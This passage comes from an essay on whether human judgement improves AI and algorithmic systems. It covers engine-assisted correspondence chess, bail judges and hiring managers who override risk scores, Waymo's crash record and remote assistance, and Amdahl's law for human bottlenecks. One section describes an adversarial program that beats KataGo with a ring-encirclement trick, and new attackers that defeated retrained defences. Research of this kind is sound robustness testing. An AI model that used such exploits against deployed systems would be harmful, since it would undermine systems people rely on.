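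He also overrules the engine when its top moves score almost the same. Choosing the highest-scoring move is then close to arbitrary, so he prefers to study how grandmasters have handled similar positions and follow a plan. Players can also compare several engines, much as the 2005 winners did, since engines built differently don't always make errors in the same positions.

Engines also reject some good moves too early. In 2017 Edwards played Evgeny Lobanov, then the reigning Russian correspondence champion, and on move 12 he made a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight by force. His engines evaluated it that way for days. But White can sacrifice a bishop four moves later and win, which the engines confirmed at high depth once Edwards set up the position after the sacrifice. He knew to look for it because he had written a book about that kind of sacrifice. Viswanathan Anand, a former world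 champion, later reached the same position and played a different move.

The Lobanov game is good evidence that a person once supplied something the engine lacked, but it is less convincing evidence about today. Edwards places it in an earlier period, before engines began to evaluate positions with neural networks, and writes that "everything has changed" since. His contribution was also to decide where the engine should search, and an ordinary program could do some of that by restarting the analysis several moves into every line the engine has dismissed.

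In his most ambitious game of the final, against Sergey Osipov, he worked out a four-step plan to force a black pawn forward, square by square, which he believed was too long for the engines to foresee. One stage took 37 moves. The next would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw, so he tried another route and drew after 119 moves. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game, without success. In paid work, that would be a very poor return on human time.

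Others think the person now mostly does harm. Commenters in *ELO rating* argue over a qualifying game in which a player captured with the wrong piece, a mistake worth about six pawns that even a weak engine spots at once. One blames a person for interfering with the engine, but it could equally have been a slip in entering the move, like the one that gave Edwards his title. An engine that submitted its own moves would have avoided both problems.

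### Why the draws can't settle it

We would expect the draws if people added nothing, but also if both players added a good deal and their contributions cancelled out, or if each added something that wasn't needed to avoid losing.

The record of the finals suggests that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. *The future of chess* (2023), a note in a computer-games journal, still lists it as an open question. If chess is a draw, a player needs only to avoid a losing mistake. Once both sides can do that nearly every time, a better move scores no more than an adequate one, and neither a stronger engine nor a stronger person improves the score.

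When most games are drawn, the better side's advantage is hard to detect from results. In a hypothetical case where only 1% of games have a winner and the better side wins three-quarters of those, it scores 50.25% overall. Distinguishing that from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 games, or nearly 12 world championship finals.

Engine developers have the same difficulty, so they start their test games from unbalanced openings. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping sides. According to *ELO rating*, developers aim for an advantage of about +1.00 on the engine's scale, at which the side that is ahead wins about half the time. Even +0.80 would produce almost nothing but pairs of draws. If an engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, it wins the pair 1½ to ½. These tests still show engines improving, although games from the normal starting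 position no longer do. An all-draw final is therefore poor evidence that its players, or their machines, were equally good.

The federation has begun to try similar ideas. One of its events uses deliberately unbalanced openings, according to players in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, which Jouni Uski started in 2025. Nickel (2025) announced another tournament in *Not all draws are the same*. A win there earns 5 points, and a draw earns 3 points for the player with more material and 1 for the opponent. Nickel writes that around 98% of the games in many events are draws. Finer scoring might separate strong teams from weak ones. But every entrant is still a person with an engine, so neither event can show what the engine would have scored alone.

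Settling whether a person still adds anything to a chess engine would require matching the engine alone against the same engine with a human partner, on equal hardware and time. The engine alone should have a sensible routine for rechecking lines it rejected, because otherwise the person gets credit for work a short script could do. A strong player and a beginner should each take turns as the partner. If they scored the same, any benefit from the person would not come from chess skill. *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* predicts roughly that result. It says that its author, who plays at about 2200, would have virtually no chance of beating a 1200-rated opponent who followed Stockfish from a sound opening.

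Starting games from fixed, unbalanced positions would produce enough wins and losses to measure, but it would take away the choice of opening, which may be where people contribute most. Letting players choose would bring back the draws. The organisers would probably have to run both versions, with a great many games in the version with free choice.

A commenter in *ELO rating* proposes an easier experiment, in which somebody would enter the federation's events, give Stockfish three minutes for each move and play whatever it chose. The commenter expects every game to be a draw, but knows nobody who would bother to try. That result would show that correspondence players don't need their days of analysis to avoid losing, though they might still need them to win.

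### The Go program that amateurs can beat

Edwards searched for positions that engines misjudge by hand. In Go, researchers trained a program to search for them.

AI passed the best human Go players in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. KataGo, a freely available program, later became even stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well and lost to human amateurs.

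The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, playing elsewhere on the board between these moves. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is almost too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board when the ring is captured. A human player would normally see the danger much earlier.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy from the games of the program that found it. In early 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. His wins showed that a person could understand and use the weakness, but they were not quite a comeback for human judgement, since a program had found it.

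KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, so the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions from the attack | 91% |
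| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A new program built on a different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring trick, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of the trick but not the trick in general. These tests are harsh because an attacker can practise indefinitely against a fixed copy of the program, which someone playing a single match against an unfamiliar program can't do.

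Beating KataGo is also different from helping it, and none of these experiments put a person beside the program to approve its moves. A partner who knew about the rings could check only for those and accept everything else. They could be much weaker than KataGo, since even beginners can count the empty points around a group. A partner who didn't know about the rings would see a confident evaluation and have no reason to object.

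KataGo is therefore far better than any person on average but worse than a moderately good player in some positions. Its rating hardly reflects this weakness, because such positions seldom come up in ordinary games. According to the theory, a weaker partner can help here because the stronger one is not better on every kind of case. How much the weakness matters depends on who picks the cases. KataGo might lose an occasional game to an ordinary opponent because of it, but Pelrine could create such a position almost every time he played. An insurance office faces both kinds of opponent. Most claimants report what happened, but a fraudster can keep sending in claims until one type gets through, then send more of that type.

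## Field records: overriding a better predictor, and cars without drivers

Records of real decisions are harder to interpret than records of chess games, where a loss shows that somebody made a mistake. A judge who jails a defendant against a computer's advice, for example, may never find out whether the defendant would have turned up for trial. But real decisions do show how people treat a better predictor when somebody's job or liberty depends on the outcome.

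### Formulas and broken legs

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how a person will behave, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. An expert can study the person's file and judge, or a clerk can put a few facts from the file into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them a formula did at least as well as the experts.

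Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later collected 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview with the person. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because a clerk can apply it in a minute.

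These studies compared experts with formulas, so they don't show what an expert could add to a formula. Meehl himself gave the best argument for the expert. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore it. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

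The example also shows how strong the reason for an override must be. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go. For staying at home to become more likely, a new fact must be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A broken leg easily passes this test. A head cold might be only twice as common among people who stay at home, which lowers the odds to 9 to 2, still an 82% chance of going. Someone who overrode the formula for every cold would be wrong about four times in five. If the formula gave a 99% chance, the new fact would have to be more than 99 times as common, so good reasons for an override become rarer as the predictor improves.

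Grove and Meehl doubt that experts' reasons for overriding a formula are usually this good. Anyone can verify a broken leg and see, without a theory, that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. Clinicians more often rely on an interpretation of something the patient said.

### Judges who depart from the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on bail judges in one American city, who decide after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, between October 2016 and March 2020 the city gave its judges a computed score for each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial, such as missing a court date or being arrested again. The judges also received a recommendation on release, which they could override.

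When a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can tell whether that person would have committed a crime or missed a court date if free. Comparing decisions with outcomes therefore can't show whether the judge was right to jail them. The outcomes of released defendants can't fill this gap, because the judge released them for seeming safer.

Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem because cases reach the city's judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two judges each see 100 similar defendants.

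| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| Lenient | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| Imaginary judge who releases everyone | 100 | about 22 | about 22% |

The last row, extrapolated from the first two, implies that about 22 − 9 = 13 of the 50 people the strict judge jailed would have misbehaved. Jailing 50 people at random would have caught 11. Repeating the estimate for each risk score shows how many the algorithm would have caught by jailing the 50 people with the highest scores. If that number is 16, the judge chose better than chance but worse than the algorithm.

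Extending the trend is partly a guess, because even the lenient judge jailed 25 people, and nobody could see how they would have behaved if released. The guess is more reliable in a court where some judges release nearly everyone.

By this kind of comparison, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Most judges' overrides were no better than random choices.

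The evidence about what sets these judges apart is only suggestive. The successful judges seem to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacks, as in the broken-leg example. They also overreact less to dramatic events. For instance, a judge who learns that a defendant they released is now accused of a violent crime might jail the next few people for no good reason.

A court could in principle let only the successful judges override the score. It would first have to work out each judge's record in this indirect way, over a great many cases. Because some judges would look good by luck, it would also need to check that the same ones stayed ahead on new cases.

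### What the score leaves out

A judge may also have aims that the score doesn't measure. Jail can make a defendant lose their job or leave their children without a parent. If a judge accepts slightly more risk for a defendant with small children, this counts as a mistake in the data. Comparing judges with an algorithm that jails the same number of people partly solves this, because judges are no longer penalized just for being lenient. But a judge whose overrides look random as predictions of misconduct may be aiming at something else.

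Other studies suggest what some of those aims are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. They returned to their usual habits shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. If their usual overrides had come from a settled concern for defendants' families, it's hard to see why that concern would have weakened before an election and recovered after it.

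Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's prediction of risk stayed the same (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*), so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation makes a mistake less risky for the judge, who can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

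*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 study, similarly describes judges who selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. They did so under pressure from heavy caseloads, public scrutiny, and the legal duty to impose the least restrictive conditions.

Judges have aims beyond accuracy, but the ones that show up in these studies have a lot to do with protecting the judge. They are a poor defence of overrides that make predictions worse. A judge's agreement with the algorithm is also weak evidence that the algorithm is right, because the judge may have agreed to avoid blame.

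### Managers who hire against a test

Employers have the same problem with missing outcomes, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was high in these jobs, so the study measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed. People hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 15% longer.

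Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a better-rated one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying in the job for about 5% less time. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better staff. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more.

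To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers looked at applicants whom managers had passed over but later hired. The greens in this group stayed longer, on average, than the yellows hired ahead of them. This is a fairly direct check, but it covers only the rejected applicants who were still available and whom the manager later wanted.

A manager might also choose someone likely to leave sooner because that person works faster. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the data they had on output per hour. They could not check everything a manager might value, such as whether the team liked the new person.

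The hiring evidence is weaker than the bail evidence in one respect, because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. An unpleasant workplace might lose staff quickly and also struggle to attract green-rated applicants, making its manager look like a bad judge of people. Comparing similar groups of applicants reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Like the trials in which kidney specialists turned down correct diagnoses from GPT-5, both studies suggest that most people intervene too often, or in the wrong cases, to improve results. In the bail study, researchers could score judges individually, and a minority did improve decisions by overriding. Removing every judge's power to override would improve the average decision but lose that minority's contribution.

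### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Judges and managers still make the final decision, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has removed people from the main task of driving. By June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

Crash rates for these cars and for human drivers are hard to compare because crashes are reported differently. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes involving a driverless car. The damage thresholds are now closer to those for human drivers, but people still leave many crashes unreported, while companies have strong business reasons to report every one that qualifies. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes serious enough to injure somebody or set off an airbag. It takes human crash rates from police records in the same cities, then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive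 most. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the type in which its advantage is smallest. Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to affect the estimate, but even allowing for that, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

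Waymo produced these figures about its own product, although other researchers can check its crash counts against federal reports. It raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It didn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on those measures.

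The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and covers only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. The figures therefore show that a Waymo is much safer than the average driver on those streets, but not how it compares with a sober professional. Waymo says no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which they judged to be 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is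 very close to Waymo's own.

The two sources differ more on San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Much of this gap may exist because they count different kinds of crash. Some may come from Waymo's adjustment for busy districts, which raises the expected human crash rate where streets are more dangerous. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

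Even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to publish. Other robotaxi companies don't release theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company also put more cars on the road.

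All these figures compare the AI alone with people alone, so they can't show whether a Waymo with an attentive person behind the wheel would be safer still. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged reportable, 25 happened while a person was supervising, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the supervised mileage. IIHS warns that in ordinary cars whose automation needs constant supervision, drivers' attention fades because watching is monotonous, and many drivers trust the technology too much. Supervising a Waymo would be even more monotonous, because the car needs help less often.

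### What the remote staff do

People still help Waymo's driverless cars. A car can send a question to a remote assistance agent when its software has low confidence about a situation. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that these agents don't watch the cars continuously and don't drive them. An agent might check whether a passenger has left the car, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software still decides whether to drive or wait, and can reject the advice. Answers arrive within seconds on average.

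At that time about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and a more senior team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to disclose how often their cars request help from remote agents, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told the senator only that requests per mile have fallen materially and that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers.

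The staffing figures set a loose upper limit on how often the cars request help. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If each request took 30 seconds and agents had no idle time, they could answer about one request every three miles. The true rate must be well below that because agents do have idle time, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it is one request every 10 miles or every 1,000.

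Without the request rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the safety record depends on the agents. Waymo says the agents don't help cars avoid collisions in real time. That is plausible, since a person who takes several seconds to answer can't brake in time for a child. Agents may still prevent some crashes by guiding cars out of confusing places before anything goes wrong.

### When too many cars ask at once

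On ordinary days, the number of agents doesn't seem to limit the fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November, about 50% more than in February. Waymo also expects requests to grow more slowly than mileage. However, this arrangement failed on one day in December 2025.

A power cut on December 20 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited at the junction until someone answered. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

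Around 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops in ordinary traffic jams. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve it.

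The city's account is harsher. Mary Ellen Carroll of San Francisco's emergency department said that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, so the delays affected the people trying to clear the streets as well as passengers.

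Stopping is supposed to be the safe fallback when a car's automation can't continue. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines incidents in which stopping caused problems. In many, first responders had to intervene, either to reach the company's remote staff or to switch off the automation by hand. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Markey that its vehicles would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no agent replied. This protects the lorry and the traffic around it, but during a blackout in a city, hundreds of cars may need somewhere to pull over at once.

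Waymo dealt with the backlog of requests to its human agents mainly by having its cars make more decisions without them, rather than by hiring enough agents for the worst day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the blackout, says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and that the company was giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. A Waymo manager later told city leaders that cars in a regional blackout "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

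This is reasonable if the agents were nearly always confirming what the car already intended to do. Waymo must have the records to check this by counting how often an agent correctly said no at a dark traffic light. It hasn't published that count, so outsiders can't judge how much the confirmations improved safety.

### When the car doesn't know it should ask

Remote help also depends on the car recognising that it has a problem. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone on Route 101. Another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents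 involved no injuries or collisions. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet later that month because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

These cases resemble Meehl's broken leg. A lane is almost always open, but today workers are standing in it. A human driver would usually understand the cones and the police officer's raised hand at once. An agent looking through the car's cameras might too, but if the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to contact the agent. The crash statistics barely measure this weakness, because their human benchmark excludes freeways and nobody was hurt in these cases.

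The agent can also be wrong. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. One incident can't show how often agents make things worse. Waymo would have to publish how often agents correct its cars and how often they mislead them. The same two rates are needed to judge whether an insurance officer is worth having.

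The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Similar failures in May had led to a pause and a recall, and the DMV noted that the November incidents came after those corrections. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

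## Speed: how a slow human stage limits a fast system

When a Waymo stopped at a dark traffic light and waited for a remote agent to reply, a faster onboard computer would not have got it moving sooner, because the delay was in the person's part of the job. Computer designers faced this problem first. In 1967 the American computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine brings smaller and smaller gains, because some of the work has to run one step at a time. The formula that follows from his argument applies equally when the slow step is a person.

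### Amdahl's law

If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the speedup for the whole job is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-hour job includes two hours of human work, such as settling what the client wants and checking the result. An AI does the other eight hours of work 100 times faster, in just under five minutes. The job now takes 2.08 hours, which is 4.8 times faster. Even if the AI took no time, the person's two hours would remain, so no AI can make this job more than five times faster.

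Each tenfold increase in the AI's speed therefore saves less time than the one before. An AI that works ten times faster than a person cuts the job from ten hours to 2.8. Making it 100 times faster saves another 43 minutes, and making it 1,000 times faster saves four more.

The pattern reverses when the AI takes over some of the person's two hours of work. The AI stays 100 times faster than a person, and the person's share of the job keeps shrinking.

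| Human work left | Length of the job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours 5 minutes | 4.8 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 |
| 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 17 |
| 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 50 |
| None | 6 minutes | 100 |

Removing the last six minutes of human work doubles the speed, about as much as removing the first hour did. A firm that automates a job piece by piece may see modest gains for years and then a very large one from a small final change.

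Amdahl's law describes a single job from start to finish, but someone with many jobs can begin the next while the AI works on the first. If each job needs two hours of human work, a person can complete 20 jobs in a 40-hour week, compared with four when they did everything themselves. That is again a fivefold gain, but it doesn't depend on the AI's speed, as long as enough copies can run side by side. The AI's speed matters mainly to a client waiting for a particular job.

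The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people tend to give a faster machine a bigger problem. If two hours of human direction are now enough for work that would once have taken 200 hours, the gain is about a hundredfold, not fivefold. This avoids Amdahl's limit only if the human part stays the same size as the job grows. Deciding what to build may not take longer for a bigger job, but checking the result usually does.

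### Sixty changes and one reviewer

Suppose AI agents make 60 changes a day to a company's software, and the one person who must approve them can review only 20. The company can let the queue grow, check a sample, or have another AI do some of the reviewing.

If every change must be reviewed before release, the backlog grows by 40 changes a day. After a five-day week, 200 are waiting, which is ten days of reviewing. After four weeks, 800 are waiting, or 40 days of reviewing. Software changes also become outdated in a way that York's insurance claims don't, because later changes often alter the same lines of code. By the time the reviewer approves a change, it may no longer fit the program.

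Matching the number of changes to the reviewer's capacity doesn't remove the delay either, because changes arrive in bursts and some take longer to read than others. If both arrivals and reading times vary at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to approval:

average time in days = 1 / (changes the reviewer can examine per day − changes that arrive per day)

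With ten changes a day, the average approval time is a tenth of a working day. It rises to half a day with 18 changes, a full day with 19, and five days with 19.8. A manager who wants quick approvals has to leave the reviewer some idle time, even though it looks like waste on a timesheet.

Sampling clears the queue but lets some errors through. If three of the 60 daily changes contain a serious fault, a random sample of 20 will include one of them on average, and the other two will go out unread. This assumes the reviewer catches every fault in the changes they read, which is generous, especially for someone in a hurry. The reviewer can do better by reading the changes most likely to cause harm, such as those that touch payments or passwords.

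In the third arrangement, a second AI reads all 60 changes. If it flags 70% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, the reviewer gets about eight changes a day, and 0.9 faults a day go out instead of two. The reviewer still has time to read 12 of the unflagged changes, which reduces the faults that go out to about 0.7 a day. But 70% may be too optimistic if the reviewing AI resembles the one that wrote the code, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as they did in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

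The company could also limit its agents to 20 changes. Whether it would lose anything depends on the value of the other 40, which the number of changes doesn't measure.

### The scarcest input

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole companies and countries. In a weak-link model, output requires many different tasks, and a surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

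The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can stand in for another. At zero, one task can't replace another at all, just as an extra left shoe is no help without a right one. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Weak-link models assume a value below one. At one-half, with the amount of all other work held fixed, the formula for the rise in output is Amdahl's law, with p as the improved tasks' share of total spending. If software were 2% of an economy and became free and unlimited, output would rise by only about 2%. If AI made 80% of the economy free and unlimited, output would rise fivefold, the same factor as the speedup in the ten-hour job.

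These results are very sensitive to the elasticity. With 80% of tasks unlimited, an elasticity of 0.2 gives a rise of only about 50%, while 0.8 gives a 625-fold rise. The elasticity for tasks that people have always done themselves is hard to measure, so economists who accept the framework can still disagree widely about what AI will do.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used the history of major US industries to estimate the model's parameters. They found that machines' productivity on a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Over 30 years, a three-point difference would multiply machines' productivity relative to people's by about 2.4. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Productivity on the tasks that people still do grows slowly, which holds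 back total output.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports the resulting forecasts of output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary and also consider faster scenarios. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, arguing that the remaining tasks will be automated sooner than Jones is "willing to imagine".

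### When quality multiplies

A weak link can also ruin a product's quality. In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else on the shuttle worked. Economists use the term "O-ring production" for work in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the good ones.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others and does them better. In an invented example, a worker has six hours to produce a report that needs data, analysis and writing. If the worker spends two hours on each task, the quality of each is 0.8. It rises to 0.9 with three hours on each of two tasks, and to 0.97 with all six hours on one. The table shows the quality of the finished report for AI systems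 at four quality levels.

| AI's quality on any task | AI does no tasks | AI does one | AI does two | AI does all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the AI is worse than the worker at every task, but giving it one task still improves the report because the worker has more time for the other two. In the third row, the AI is far better than the worker was at the start, but the worker should still do one task. To replace the worker completely, the AI has to beat the 0.97 that the worker can reach with all six hours.

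Comparing AI with people task by task, under the usual time pressure, therefore makes people look more replaceable than they are. Gans and Goldfarb draw the same conclusion about the indices that economists use to estimate how many jobs AI threatens. They also show that workers' pay can rise under partial automation, because the human task that still holds up the system becomes more valuable as the machines get better at the rest.

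This assumes that the worker spends the time saved on the remaining task. If an employer responds to automation by tripling the number of reports, the reviewer gets no extra time for any of them.

### Do the weak links last?

The economist Pascual Restrepo replies that AI eventually automates the essential tasks, meaning those that growth depends on. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that power keeps growing. Once the essential tasks are automated, the economy grows in line with its computing power. People may keep some work, but only work that growth doesn't depend on.

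Restrepo and Jones agree about how a slow human task limits a system, but disagree about how long such tasks will last. In Amdahl's terms, 1 − p shrinks over time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can take off despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. An older review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considers the possibility that laws or a preference for things made by people keep large parts of the economy human for good. It still calls the bottleneck objection "relatively weak", because output could rise enormously before reaching the ceiling.

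A company can't use any of these models to predict when its own human stages will disappear. Those stages may last longer than the technology requires, partly because people learn from doing tasks a machine could do. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. A programmer who stops writing code, for instance, may get worse at judging other people's code. Automating the remaining tasks then adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

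Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports, from interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Adding AI to an existing procedure without such changes leaves the human steps in place.

### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic has also published the most detailed record of people slowing AI down at work, based on its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines usage logs with calendars, personnel records, surveys and 17 interviews. Anthropic sells these agents, and its staff are probably the keenest users anywhere, so the figures don't describe an ordinary office.

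By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains how the researchers counted. They assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week and added up the running time of all agents, including any that other agents started, but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. If employees work 60 hours, the ratio falls from six to one to four to one. An agent's hour also isn't equivalent to a person's hour, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents do six times as much work.

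Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Meanwhile, employees spent more of their effort managing agents. Writing instructions for groups of agents, tracking them and reviewing their results rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Reading everything the agents produce would be impossible for many employees. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the study's estimates of the weekly reading time at 250 words a minute:

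| Department | Hours a week to read all agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

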